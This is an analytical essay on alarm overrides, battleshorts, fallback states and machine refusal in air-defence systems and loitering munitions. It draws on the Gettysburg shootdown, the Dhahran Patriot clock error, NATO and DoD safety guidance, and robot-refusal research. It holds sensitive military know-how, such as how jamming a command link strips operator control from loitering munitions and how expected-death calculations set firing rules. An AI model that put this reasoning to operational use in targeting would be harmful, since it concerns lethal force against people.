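At least some of the crew knew about these faults, since watchstanders repeatedly mentioned IFF problems in interviews with investigators. But the watch changed while the jets were flying back to the carrier, and the new operators did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). To an operator who believes that IFF is working, an aircraft that gives no friendly reply looks much more suspicious than it should.

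Investigators nevertheless put most of the blame on the captain. They judged his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong given the "totality of information" available to the crew (Breaking Defense, 2025). They also criticised over-reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The U.S. Navy's summary lists three contributing causes: too little joint training with the rest of the strike group, poor cohesion across the group, and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, which presumably means nobody challenged the captain firmly enough.

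The case casts doubt on the design of the invented battery, which relies on the operator's approval when the IFF self-test fails. On the Gettysburg, a person decided whether to fire and got it wrong, using information from the same faulty equipment. The crew also had good reason to fear that the next track would be a missile, because the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. Human approval protects a friendly pilot only if the human has another way to identify the aircraft and knows that it is needed.

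### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a U.S. Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery on duty there did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

The Patriot's computer counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched it on. To predict a missile's path, the software had to convert that count into seconds. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimals, so the computer cut off the remaining digits and lost about a ten-millionth of a second on every count. The error grew for as long as the computer ran. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* gives it as 0.0275 seconds after eight hours and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours.

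A third of a second matters because the radar confirms a target by predicting where it will be next. After an initial detection, the software calculates that position from the object's speed and the time of the detection, then examines only that part of the radar beam, called the range gate. At about 3,750 miles per hour, the speed GAO uses as an example, a missile covers some 575 metres in 0.3433 seconds. GAO found that the Dhahran battery had been running continuously for over 100 hours. Its software looked for the Scud in the wrong place and lost track of it.

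A spurious initial detection would also have left the range gate empty, so the crew had no obvious sign of a fault. The Army did have a warning from outside the system. Two weeks earlier, Israeli data had shown that Patriot lost accuracy after eight hours of continuous running. Army officials corrected the software, and the new version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. In the meantime, a simple alarm set for eight hours after the last restart would have flagged the danger, but nobody had built one because nobody had expected a Patriot to run for so long.

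### What a refusal would have changed

Suppose each of these weapons and sensors had been designed with refusal, a response in which a machine declines a command and gives the reason, and would have refused any order to suppress an alarm.

| Case | Who or what decided to fire | What happened to the warning | Would refusing to suppress it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | Nobody fired | An operator reportedly turned off the sound | Possibly |
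| Patriot, 2003 | A largely automatic system with a crew | Nothing warned of the wrong classifications | No |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain | Some of the crew knew of the faults, but the new watch did not | No |
| Dhahran, 1991 | The battery did not fire | The battery had no alarm for the fault | No |

Even for the Stark, the benefit of an audible warning is uncertain. The receiver would have had to recognise the missiles, and the crew would have had to believe an alarm that had often been false. They would also have had very little time. Sharp found that the chaff launchers were ready only seconds before the first missile hit. An audible warning might have led someone to launch chaff against the second missile, which the U.S. Naval Institute blames for the casualties. But Sharp found that the first missile, whose warhead never exploded, did more damage because it carried burning propellant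 deeper into the ship.

On the Gettysburg, a more modest feature might have done more good: a fault notice that stayed on the display until someone repaired the IFF system. The new watch would then have known about the fault, as the previous watch did. This would not have guaranteed a better decision, since the captain misjudged other information too.

A weapon might be designed not to fire while it had a serious fault. On the Gettysburg, that would have saved the jet, but it could also have left the cruiser unable to use its missiles for weeks in waters where the Houthis were attacking ships. In Iraq, a rule that stopped Patriots from firing whenever IFF was unreliable might have saved three airmen, but if it applied to every target, it would also have stopped the batteries from engaging the nine ballistic missiles. At Dhahran, the rule would have had no effect unless the battery could detect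 its own clock error.

These four accidents are also a biased sample, because the military investigates when it loses people or equipment. A crew that bypasses an interlock and shoots down an incoming missile is much less likely to appear in a public report, so we cannot estimate from these accidents how often overrides do more good than harm.

Sharp's report describes one override that may have helped. After the first missile hit the Stark, the crew put the main engines on "Battle Override", a setting that keeps a warship's gas turbines from shutting down automatically for most faults. The engines took in soot and suffered salt-water damage, but they kept running for nearly two hours, until the captain ordered them stopped. The crew later ran them with their module doors open to draw smoke out of the ship. The report does not say whether the engines would have shut themselves down without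 the override.

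## How overrides are built into weapons

The "Battle Override" setting on the Stark's engines was a form of battleshort. The name comes from the practice of bridging, or "shorting", a machine's fuses before combat so that a blown fuse could not stop it. Some warships have battleshort fuses for the motors that aim their guns. These are copper bars sized to fit the fuse holders. NATO's definition covers any capability to bypass safety features, such as protection against overheating or overloaded circuits, in order to complete the mission.

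A battleshort lets the crew order a machine to keep running despite certain faults, which its designers choose in advance. The crew decides when to give the order. The hard part for designers is preventing the order from applying to other faults or staying in effect after the fight.

### Why a crew would risk a motor

Suppose a gun's motor overheats during an attack. If it keeps running, it has a 50% chance of burning out. If a cut-out stops it, the ship is one percentage point more likely to sink. On average, bypassing the cut-out therefore loses half a motor but saves a hundredth of a ship, so it is worthwhile if the ship is worth more than 50 motors, even before counting the people on board.

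This calculation leaves out the rest of the battle. Overriding the cut-out can burn out a motor that could usually have run again after cooling. If the attack is likely to last an hour and the motor would burn out in five minutes, the crew may do better to let it cool and use the gun later.

A copper bar also removes more protection than the crew want. The fuse it replaces would have blown if a motor was overworked, but also if a short circuit could start a fire. The bar is hard to remove during a fight, and nothing on the control panel shows it is there. A switch avoids most of these problems. Computers at a tracking station for the Apollo moon missions had one labelled "battle short", which bypassed the protections against bad voltage, high temperature and failed cooling fans. The staff used it very briefly, at moments such as Apollo 8's entry into lunar orbit.

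### Battle Short on the Patriot's generators

The Patriot has a more selective battleshort in its power plant, a truck with two 150-kilowatt generators. According to the technical manual *TM 9-6115-669-13&P*, the plant can power both the radar and the engagement control station, the cabin from which the crew run the battery. A generator normally shuts itself down when it detects any of several faults, and the manual's operating instructions list which of those shutdowns "Battle Short" disables.

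| Faults that no longer stop the generator | Faults that still stop it |
|---|---|
| Battery-charging control | Frequency too high or too low |
| Oil pressure | Overload |
| Oil temperature and cylinder head | Reserve power |
| Voltage too high or too low | |
| Generator too hot | |

Most of the disabled shutdowns protect the generator itself, such as the one for low oil pressure, which can wreck an engine. The shutdowns for overload and wrong frequency stay active, perhaps because a generator in either condition may be unable to supply usable power anyway. But NATO gives overload protection as an example of what a battleshort bypasses, so a crew that moves from one machine to another cannot assume that the switch does the same thing on both.

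The control station normally turns on Battle Short automatically by signaling the power plant during certain phases of radar operation, when a loss of power would be especially harmful. The crew can also turn it on with a single switch, which lights two lamps, and they turn it off by hand. The manual limits use of the switch to short periods, to avoid damaging the generator, but gives no limit in minutes. It also includes a troubleshooting chart for when the bypass itself fails.

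In at least one real air-defence system, a computer already overrides fault protection by itself. This seems reasonable for a generator, where the main risk is to the machine. It would be much harder to defend if the same signal bypassed the IFF interlock in the invented battery, because friendly pilots would bear the risk and nobody would have decided to impose it on them.

### Cutting short a radar's self-test

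Some overrides skip all or part of a test rather than disabling a protection. The Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards consortium, includes one in its *Open Architecture Radar Interface Standard (OARIS)*, which defines the messages exchanged between a combat management system and its radars. A radar that is testing or calibrating itself obeys only a few commands, but if "Battle Override" is on, the combat management system can order it to standby before the test or calibration is finished.

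Skipping a test is riskier when a fault is more likely. With the invented IFF figures from earlier, the crew would miss a real fault in about one of every 1,000 skipped tests on an ordinary day. After an explosion near the antenna mast, when one set in twenty is faulty, they would miss one in about every 21 skipped tests.

Before a radar in standby can be used in combat, it still has to become "ready" and then "online", and the combat system has to command it to transmit. OMG describes a ready radar as one that has completed its tests and calibration "as necessary", so someone still has to decide how much testing is necessary.

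The combat system sets the override by sending a request, which the radar can accept or reject. If the radar accepts, it reports the new setting back. Only one controller at a time can command the radar, a status OMG calls "mastership". When mastership is free, the radar grants it to the first controller that requests it, and OMG specifies that no controller outranks another. Another controller can take over only if the current one gives up mastership or loses contact, or if the new one sends a special command that forces the change. These rules determine which controller commands the radar, but they don't establish who is operating it or whether that person has the authority to order an override.

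The standard also makes the combat system responsible for requesting the override's initial state from the radar but defines no message for doing so, according to OMG's *Description of Control_Battle_Override protocol is inconsistent* (2022), an issue report from an engineer at BAE Systems. A combat system that restarts during a battle might therefore be unable to tell whether the override is on until it sends a new setting and gets a reply. OMG deferred the fix to a later version.

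### NATO's rules for munitions software

NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016) requires software to return the hardware to a safe state when it detects an unsafe condition, and it forbids designs that let anyone circumvent a condition the weapon has detected. It makes an exception for battleshorts if nobody can activate one by accident or without authorisation. The designers must also identify which conditions the battleshort can safely override and verify by analysis that the risk is acceptable.

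If the invented battery followed these rules, the commander could choose only from a list of overrides that engineers had analysed beforehand. An order to suppress everything would have no effect on an alarm outside that list. It therefore matters that the list draws on both engineers, who know what a bypass may break, and crews, who know when they would want one. The *Software System Safety Handbook* (Alberico, Bozarth and colleagues, 1999), a guide for the American armed services, recommends a software safety working group that includes representatives of the users, and such a group would be well placed to settle the list.

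NATO also requires that operators be unable to clear a safety-related alert unless they correct the problem or take the further steps that the current operation needs. During an engagement, the step that completes the operation may be to fire, so a designer could read the second condition as permission to let the operator clear an IFF alarm by shooting. A safer reading is that the operator may finish the operation, but the fault must stay on the display until someone repairs it.

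"Suppress" might mean any of five commands. Acknowledging an alarm complies with these rules, as does silencing its sound if the warning stays on the screen. A bypass needs the prior analysis. An order to stop recording conflicts with a separate requirement to log errors in safety-related routines and bring them to the operator's attention. NATO also wants designers to prevent "silent mode changes", in which a system enters a different safety-related state without the operator's knowledge. Silencing the motor alarm could lead to such a change, because the cut-out stays active.

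Some protections should be isolated from the weapon's other software. For these, NATO provides for a safety kernel, a small protected program that enforces the most important safety rules. No other program may corrupt, misdirect, delay or inhibit it, and if it fails, the weapon must return to a safe state. Suppose the battery's designers put the IFF interlock in the kernel. Neither a bug in the target recogniser nor anything it had learned in training could then switch the interlock off. The override controls would have to send requests to the kernel, which would hold the list of permitted overrides.

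A kernel cannot correct bad information, however. If a faulty IFF set passes its self-test, the kernel does not intervene. NATO also cites the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine involved in fatal accidents, as a reason not to rely on software alone. Its makers had replaced most of the hardware interlocks with software, and a counter that could not count past 255 contributed to its failure.

Another weakness of override software is that it rarely runs. NATO cites a case study of a fault-tolerant switching system in which about two-thirds of the failures caused by design errors arose in the part that detected and responded to errors. An override used only in battle could easily contain similar mistakes, so crews should practise using it with simulated faults.

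These requirements are guidance. NATO tells designers to adapt them to each system rather than use them as a checklist, so two weapons could both follow the document and have quite different overrides.

### One action to stop, two to continue

NATO's rules make it easier to stop a hazardous function than to start one. An operator must be able to stop a missile launch and make the missile safe with a single action. Starting a hazardous function takes at least two different actions, so that pressing one button by accident cannot launch a missile, and the software must check that the actions come in the right order.

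This makes sense if stopping by mistake does less harm than firing by mistake. But during a raid on the invented airfield, an accidental stop could let a cruise missile through. Designers have some room to guard against accidental stops, because NATO's "single action" can consist of pressing two keys at once.

NASA's *SWE-134*, which applies to safety-critical and mission-critical software, requires at least two independent actions for an operator override, to prevent accidental ones. An operator might touch an on-screen control and then press a physical button, or confirm the override and then enter a code.

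A weapon designer would have to adapt NASA's rule, which requires two actions for an override, before using it. The U.S. Department of Defense uses "override" to mean an operator's command to stop a weapon. Under that definition, NASA's rule would require two actions to stop a weapon, whereas NATO calls for one. The designer should apply the two-action rule only to overrides that keep the weapon operating.

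One operator can perform both of NASA's actions. They guard against a bumped switch or a misread menu, but not against a bad decision that the operator makes deliberately. For that, some designs might require a second person to agree. (NATO's guidance does contain a "Two Person Rule", but it concerns software development and requires at least two people to know each module thoroughly.)

A second person helps only if they judge independently. Suppose each of two people would approve a bad override one time in ten. If they judge separately, both will approve it one time in a hundred. If the second goes along with the first nine times out of ten, they will approve about 9% of bad overrides, barely better than one person alone. On the Gettysburg, many people could have challenged the captain, but the Navy still listed a lack of forceful backup among the causes of the shootdown.

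Requiring a second person to agree also blocks some justified overrides. If two people each wrongly reject 10% of justified overrides, independently of each other, requiring both to agree raises the share rejected from 10% to 19%. In a raid, some of those rejections could lead to deaths.

### The three alarms in one override sequence

A designer could combine these rules into a sequence of six steps:

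1. **Request.** The operator selects one alarm and one command, using two independent actions. There is no button for "all alarms".
2. **Authority check.** The software checks, with a key or a code, that the person may order this override.
3. **Display of what is lost.** The screen shows which protection will go and who may get hurt.
4. **Second person.** Where other people are at risk, someone else has to agree.
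5. **Expiry.** The protection returns after a set time or event.
6. **Record.** The log stores the alarm, the command, the names and the times. It may later serve as evidence.

The steps should differ between the three alarms in the invented battery, because the alarms put different people at risk.

| | Overheating motor | Possible misfire | Failed IFF self-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override requested | Keep turning the launcher | Fire the launcher's other missiles | Engage one object, or stay in automatic mode |
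| Who may order it | Operator | Commander | Commander |
| What the screen shows | The motor may burn out, with an estimate of when | A missile may ignite beside soldiers | Friendly aircraft may look hostile |
| Second person | None | Someone who can see the launcher | Someone with another way to identify aircraft |
| When it ends | After ten minutes | After one firing | After one engagement, or ten minutes in automatic mode |

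Even in the simplest case, an override of the cut-out on a launcher's motor, expiry can cause problems. After ten minutes of running past its limit, the motor will be hotter than when the alarm sounded, so the cut-out will stop the launcher as soon as the override expires, perhaps in the middle of an engagement. The software should warn the operator a minute beforehand and offer a short extension.

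For the misfire, a second person in the cabin would add little, because nobody there can see whether the soldiers have moved away. Someone who can see the launcher from a safe distance should give the confirmation, ideally with a physical switch. NATO has a similar rule that bars computers from controlling interlock overrides for tests, training and maintenance. The designers might also decide that no analysis could justify firing next to a missile that may ignite, particularly as the battery has other launchers. They would then leave this override out, and the battery would need a way to refuse the order.

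For the IFF alarm, the second person should have information that does not come from the suspect equipment. An air traffic controller at the airfield might know that an ambulance flight is due.

Expiry matters most for the IFF alarm, because a forgotten bypass leaves the battery in automatic mode after the raid. If one friendly aircraft flies into range every hour on average, at random times, there is about a 15% chance that at least one will arrive during a ten-minute bypass. If the bypass lasts through an eight-hour watch, the crew should expect eight. The operator should not be able to extend the bypass from ten minutes to eight hours at the console. NATO generally forbids operators to change safety-related timings there, and where a design needs an exception, the computer must check that the new value is reasonable.

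### Where time pressure breaks the sequence

Suppose each override takes 15 seconds: three to make the request, two for the authority check, five to read the screen and five for the second person to agree. Three overrides in a row would take 45 seconds. A drone flying at 50 metres per second would cover a little over two kilometres in that time, and the crew might accept the delay. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second would cover more than 11 kilometres. If the radar had detected it 20 kilometres away, the overrides would use more than half the available time.

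The operator also has to approve every shot while the battery is out of automatic mode. If each approval takes five seconds, an operator who spends 45 seconds on overrides loses the time to approve nine shots.

Designers can save much of that time by treating the alarms differently. The motor override could come on automatically during a raid, like the Patriot's Battle Short. The misfire can usually wait while the other launchers fire. That leaves only the IFF alarm and 15 seconds. Cutting the same steps from all three alarms would save time on the IFF alarm by removing the second person, who is a friendly pilot's best protection.

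Commanders will probably want to save time by authorising overrides before the raid starts. This is reasonable for motor faults, because the worst outcome is much the same whenever the fault occurs. Bypassing the identification friend or foe (IFF) interlock in advance would cover faults that nobody yet knows about, and the screen could describe only a hypothetical risk. A narrower advance order would be safer. For example, the commander could authorise the battery to keep engaging objects that fly towards the airfield at the speed and height of a cruise missile, and leave everything else to the operator. Some friendly aircraft might still fly this way, so the commander would need to know which flights were due.

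Steps that work well in a trial may also become less effective with repeated use. If the crew go through the full sequence for each of the IFF test's twenty or so false alarms a week, they will soon stop reading the screen, and the second person will agree out of habit. A self-test that raised fewer false alarms would do more to prevent this than another confirmation step.

A reliable override can also make a crew more willing to tolerate a fault. The Stark's captain tolerated his faulty Phalanx gun partly because he had heard that it worked in "Battle Short". Merely logging each override would not have changed his mind, but the software could also count overrides and send the maintenance crew a repair request after, say, the third override of the same alarm.

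## What a faulty weapon should do when nobody resolves the fault

An operator can override an alarm only if they notice it and have time to respond. If the operator is busy, injured or out of radio contact, the weapon does whatever its designers chose in advance as the fallback. For many weapons, the obvious fallback is to hold fire. But if a ship's gun holds fire during a missile attack, the ship may be lost, so designers have to choose a fallback for each weapon and each fault, and sometimes for each phase of a mission.

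### Designing for failure

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) defines three ways a system can respond to a malfunction. A fail-safe system enters a state whose risk is known to be acceptable after any malfunction that affects safety. A fail-operational system keeps working despite a particular malfunction. A system that degrades gracefully gives up some functions in planned steps and keeps the essential ones.

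Fail-operational designs usually need duplicate parts. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) gives the example of a driverless convoy truck with duplicate sensors and controls for its steering. Duplicates add weight and cost, so a small, single-use drone will probably have few of them. The invented battery degrades gracefully when a failed IFF self-test takes it out of automatic mode, because it can still fire.

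### Why a weapon has no single safe state

The safest response to an unresolved fault depends on the situation. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. If its target recogniser fails over a town, holding fire is safer than attacking. But a ship with a missile coming in may be lost if its weapons hold fire. The Stark's Phalanx gun was in standby, a safe setting in harbour, when the missiles hit the ship.

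The Department of Defense's 2021 guide gives two conflicting definitions of a safe state. The main text defines it as a state with an acceptable level of risk for the situation, so "weapons armed" is unsafe in transport but safe when engaging a target, "except to the enemy". The glossary defines it as a state in which the system can do no harm to humans or anything else. A firing weapon can never meet the glossary's definition, and a designer who followed it would build an air-defence battery that shut down at every serious fault.

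Even stopping a vehicle can be dangerous. The same guide describes a ground vehicle that loses its radio link and rolls down a slope into people. It also describes an unmanned boat that snaps a steering cable, enters its preset "safe" state, and spins until it runs out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch would have helped in the boat's case.

Nuclear weapons are much closer to having one safe state. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) requires software that detects an unrecoverable fault affecting a critical signal, such as the commands to arm or launch, to stop the signal and return to a known safe state. The software must treat the failure as though the humans had withdrawn their intent to use the weapon, and must try to send a command that makes the weapon safe, even if the weapon is about to lose power. The Air Force evidently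 considers an accidental launch so much worse than a failed one that the tactical situation does not matter. The difference is rarely that large for conventional weapons.

### The fallbacks and what they need

A fallback is useless if it depends on the part that has failed. The table shows what each one typically needs.

| Fallback | Power | Position | Radio link | Engine and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
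| Hold fire | No, if firing needs power | No | No | No |
| Hand back to manual control | Yes | Usually | Yes, if the operator is remote | Yes, for a vehicle |
| Return | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loiter | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Abort onto empty ground | Yes | Yes | No | Steering, and sometimes an engine |
| Self-deactivate | No, if a dead battery disarms it | No | No | No |
| Self-destruct | Usually | Yes, to avoid bystanders | No | No |

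Holding fire requires the fewest working parts, although a short circuit in the firing circuit could still make the weapon fire. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide recommends that a weapon with a detected fault in its target classification alert the operator and stop selecting or engaging targets by itself. But it also recommends that an unmanned system under hostile fire put the defence of personnel first, even at the risk of catastrophic damage to itself. Under the second recommendation, a system with an overheating motor should keep operating while it defends people under fire. If the fault is in the target recogniser instead, the two recommendations conflict.

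A faulty weapon can return to manual control only if someone is there to take over. The Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, has a remote operator who can abort its mission, according to the manufacturer's brochure, *HAROP* (IAI, 2025). If the fault is in the operator's console, another station may have to take control. The Department of Defense wants the first operator to keep control until the second confirms that all the necessary data has arrived, but the first operator can't do that if the console is dead. The weapon may also run out of time before the new operator understands the situation.

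Returning to base suits an expensive drone with enough fuel, but it may bring a live weapon back to friendly troops. The 2021 guide describes a drone that loses its link just after receiving a command to fire, with its weapons already energised. If the link comes back on the way home, the drone should go to the state its operators expect and not act on a command that arrives late. The Department of Defense therefore suggests limiting how long an undelivered message stays valid. Some missions go too far for the drone to get home, so planners need to choose places along the route where it can land or destroy itself.

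Loitering gives the link time to recover. The Harpy can stay up for as long as nine hours, according to Defense Mirror's *Precision in the Skies*, and Britain's Fire Shadow for six, according to Forces News' *Loitering Munitions*. But the Harpy also hunts by loitering, and can attack a radar as soon as the radar switches on, so loitering as a fallback has to include a block on attacking. Loitering also uses fuel that another fallback may need. A drone with 30 minutes of fuel that is 20 minutes from base can wait only ten minutes before it can no longer get back.

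Aborting onto empty ground means steering the weapon to a place where a crash should hurt nobody. A drone that has lost its engine may be able to glide there. One that has lost satellite navigation can estimate its position from its motion sensors, but if the error grows by a kilometre an hour, after three hours the drone could miss a safe zone two kilometres across. People may also have moved into the zone since the planners chose it.

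A self-deactivating weapon makes itself unable to explode as intended. Some landmines do this when their batteries run down, so losing power triggers the fallback instead of preventing it. However, the explosive remains, and a child or an enemy soldier could find it.

Self-destruction can remove that danger and keep the weapon out of enemy hands. The Israeli Delilah missile, which can loiter but cannot land, destroys itself when its operator aborts the mission. But an explosion over a town could cause the harm that the fallback should prevent. A false alarm would also destroy a working weapon, so the Department of Defense advises alerting the operator first and giving them a chance to cancel the self-destruction.

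An operator's abort command needs similar protection from the fault. The guide recommends keeping the command separate from the AI software, and possibly giving it its own communication path.

### When the radio link fails

Without a radio link, a remote operator cannot see or answer an alarm. The Department of Defense's 2007 guide requires an unmanned system that unexpectedly loses its command link to enter a predetermined state. Designers can do this with a timer that restarts whenever a valid message arrives. If the timer runs out, the system enters that state.

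Choosing the timer's length involves a trade-off like the one in choosing an alarm's threshold. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 250 metres in five seconds and six kilometres in two minutes. A two-minute timer could therefore let a faulty drone reach the next town, while a five-second timer would send a drone home whenever a hill briefly blocked the signal. The weapon must also be programmed to allow for planned silence, such as when its operators stop transmitting to avoid detection.

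The Department of Defense's 2021 guide adds that a weapon with communication problems should not engage targets that no human has selected beforehand, and that earlier approvals should expire. An approval to attack a truck, for example, may become dangerous within an hour if the truck parks outside a hospital.

An enemy can exploit any fallback that begins when the link fails. If every drone returns home after losing contact, a jammer that costs less than one drone can turn back a whole attack. *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability* finds that makers advertise most existing loitering munitions as letting an operator approve strikes, monitor the weapon over a two-way data link and call off an attack. Jamming that link removes all three controls at once.

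This gives designers a strong reason to let the weapon finish the mission alone. Early versions of the Switchblade could do so, and the V2U reportedly can too. According to Defense Mirror, the Harpy can search for targets even where satellite navigation is unavailable.

IAI claims that the Harop is immune to jamming of satellite navigation, but that immunity would not protect the radio signal that carries an abort command. If that signal were jammed, the operator could not call the munition back, even if it could still navigate accurately.

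When a drone attacks autonomously without a link, nobody can deal with other faults either. If its target recogniser develops a fault, for example, the alarm reaches no one. American policy calls for a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as intended to stop or ask the operator, so a drone without a link would have to stop.

A sensible compromise is to let a drone that has only lost its link continue against a target its operator recently approved, but have it abort if it also detects a fault that might endanger bystanders. An enemy could not then turn back every drone just by jamming the link, though one who could also trigger false sensor faults still might.

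### The stop-or-continue rule

Designers can choose between stopping and continuing by comparing two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real. Let *C* be the added loss from continuing with a faulty weapon instead of stopping it, and *S* the added loss from stopping a sound weapon instead of letting it continue. Continuing is better on average only if

*pC* < (1 − *p*)*S*

which is the same as saying that *C*/*S* must be less than (1 − *p*)/*p*.

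After one failed IFF self-test, *p* is about 4.5%, and continuing is better if *C* is less than about 21 times *S*. After two independent failed tests, *p* is about 69%, and continuing is better only if *C* is less than about 0.44 times *S*.

An alarm that is probably false can therefore still be a good reason to stop. For a loitering munition over a town, *S* may be one wasted drone and one missed target, while *C* may include the people in an apartment building, so the munition should abort even if the alarm has only a 4.5% chance of being real. In the earlier gun example, stopping to save the motor could lose the ship, so the gun should keep firing even if the alarm has a 69% chance of being real.

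The invented battery is a closer case. Suppose an evacuation flight with 150 people on board has a 15% chance of coming within range in the next ten minutes. If the IFF set has failed and the battery stays in automatic mode, the battery has a 50% chance of shooting down the flight if the flight comes within range. The expected loss is then about 11 lives. Suppose also that leaving automatic mode would let through enough extra missiles to kill one person on average.

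*S* is then one life. *C* is about ten, because a battery with a broken identification friend or foe (IFF) set still stops missiles and saves that one person. The battery should stay in automatic mode after one failed test and switch out of it after two.

Stopping and continuing need not be the only options. Suppose the battery could stay automatic only against objects with the speed and height of a cruise missile. Assume that this keeps nine-tenths of the protection and removes nine-tenths of the danger to the flight. The expected deaths would be:

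| Response | *p* = 4.5% | *p* = 69% |
|---|---|---|
| Stay fully automatic | 0.5 | 7.8 |
| Automatic against missile-like objects only | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Operator approves every shot | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The restricted mode does best in both columns, which is a good argument for graceful degradation. However, its lead at 69% is small and would disappear if the restriction removed only 80% of the danger. The last row also assumes that the operator never approves a shot at the evacuation flight, and the Gettysburg shootdown is a reason to doubt that.

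### What the rule hides

The answer can depend heavily on how well the designers know *p*. In the example, manual approval becomes better than full automatic mode when *p* reaches about 9%. If the two tests share causes of false alarms, *p* after two failures can be about 8% rather than 69%, which would favour staying in automatic mode.

Someone also has to set *C*. If the manufacturer sets it, a commander may rely on a judgement about acceptable deaths without knowing that it exists. If the commander sets it during a raid, the incoming missiles may get too much weight compared with an evacuation flight that appears only as an entry on a schedule. Setting the values before the fight, with the commander's agreement and a written record, would at least let other people question them.

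The calculation above gives a passenger on the flight the same weight as a resident of the town. An armed force might give its own soldiers more weight, and a large enough weight would justify almost any risk to outsiders. But equal weights can also give uncomfortable results. If the evacuation flight were an air ambulance carrying four people, the expected loss would fall to 0.3 lives, less than the one life that automatic mode saves. The rule would then keep the battery in automatic mode even if the IFF fault were certain. Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to stop an enemy from doing so, and they would reject that result unless *C* gave extra weight to deaths that the battery itself causes.

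Time is also short in the earlier override example, where the cruise missile arrives 80 seconds after the radar detects it. A computer can do the multiplication almost instantly, but it cannot work out on its own how many people are on a flight or whether the flight has been delayed. Designers will therefore have to store most values in advance and let the crew update a few, such as the flights due. A loitering munition that has lost its link cannot receive even those updates. After several hours in the air, it may still be using a value of *C* that someone set when the market below was empty.

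## How a weapon could be built to refuse

If designers leave out an override, such as the one for firing from the launcher with the possible misfire, the weapon needs a way to refuse a commander who orders the action anyway. The four designs below are prototypes or proposals, and only two of them are for weapons.

### Refusals, interlocks and malfunctions

Suppose the operator of the invented battery presses "fire" for the second launcher and nothing happens. An interlock may have blocked the command, or a cable may have broken. The two look the same from the cabin, so the operator may keep pressing the button, or send someone out to inspect a launcher with a live missile on it.

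An interlock blocks firing when a certain condition is met, whether or not anyone has ordered the weapon to fire, while a refusal responds to a command. Caponetto (2023), in *The pragmatic structure of refusal*, classes refusals as "second-turn" acts, meaning that they reply to something another person has said. A machine that refuses therefore has to identify the command, check it before acting, and send back an answer. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, point out that it is easy to build a machine that ignores its users. They want every refusal to come with reasons and people to be able to overrule some refusals.

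A weapon can combine an interlock that blocks firing with separate software that explains the refusal, so that the launcher stays locked even if the software crashes. But the explanation is only as reliable as the alarm behind it. If the misfire sensor gives a false alarm, the operator gets a clear and convincing reason for a refusal that should not have happened.

A refusal is more useful if it includes an alternative. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a supervisor who tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot can lift it anyway, refuse and express worry, or refuse and offer to bring a dolly. Similarly, the battery could report that the second launcher has a possible misfire and that the third can reach the same target. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that the phrasing of a refusal matters. During a raid, an expression of worry would mostly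 add to the text the operator has to read.

### Five tests before accepting a command

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, added refusals to the control software of a small humanoid robot. The robot takes in a spoken command, the speaker's role and readings from its own sensors. It should accept the command only if it passes five tests:

1. **Knowledge.** Does the robot know how to do this?
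2. **Capacity.** Is it physically able to?
3. **Priority and timing.** Can it do this right now?
4. **Role.** Does the speaker's position oblige the robot to obey?
5. **Permissibility.** Would obeying break a rule?

The software combines the last two tests in one line of logic. The robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to and is not permitted to leave the goal undone. It is always permitted to leave an unsafe goal undone, meaning one that might harm anyone, including the robot. The software also distinguishes supervisors, who can order ordinary actions, from administrators, who can order reserved ones as well. In the battery, the operator might be a supervisor and the commander an administrator, with the IFF override as a reserved action.

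In the demonstration, the robot stands at the edge of a raised surface and a person tells it to walk forward. Its sonar detects no surface ahead, so it declines and gives that reason. The person repeats the order, and the robot declines again because walking would be unsafe. The person then promises to catch it. The robot accepts this as an exception to its safety rule and walks.

Anyone who can make the robot a promise can overrule its refusal, because the robot cannot check whether the promise is true. A commander in the cabin who tells the battery that the soldiers have moved away from the second launcher may be guessing, so the override sequence relies on someone who can see them.

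The robot also based its second refusal on what it had stored after the first sonar reading, rather than taking a new one. A weapon that worked this way could keep refusing after the fault had cleared. If "unsafe" covers possible harm to anyone, every shot at a crewed enemy bomber is unsafe. Briggs and Scheutz call their demonstrations a proof of concept and had not yet evaluated the system systematically.

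### Arkin's governor and its override

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It receives the proposed attack, sensor data about the target and its surroundings, and a list of constraints that people have written based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may shoot).

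The governor checks the prohibitions first and blocks the attack if any applies. It then looks for an obligation, a rule for this mission that requires the attack, and blocks the attack if there is none. Finally, it searches for a weapon and a release point that keep the expected damage acceptable for a target of that importance. When it blocks an attack, it reports which constraint led it to do so.

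Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in simulation, with invented figures for how far each weapon's damage would reach. In one scenario, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

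The design assumes that the robot can identify its targets accurately, which the battery's IFF fault puts in doubt. If a faulty IFF set makes a friendly jet look hostile, the governor will work as designed but treat the jet as an enemy. Designers could reduce this danger by prohibiting the weapon from firing whenever the IFF self-test has failed, but this would not cover faults that the test misses.

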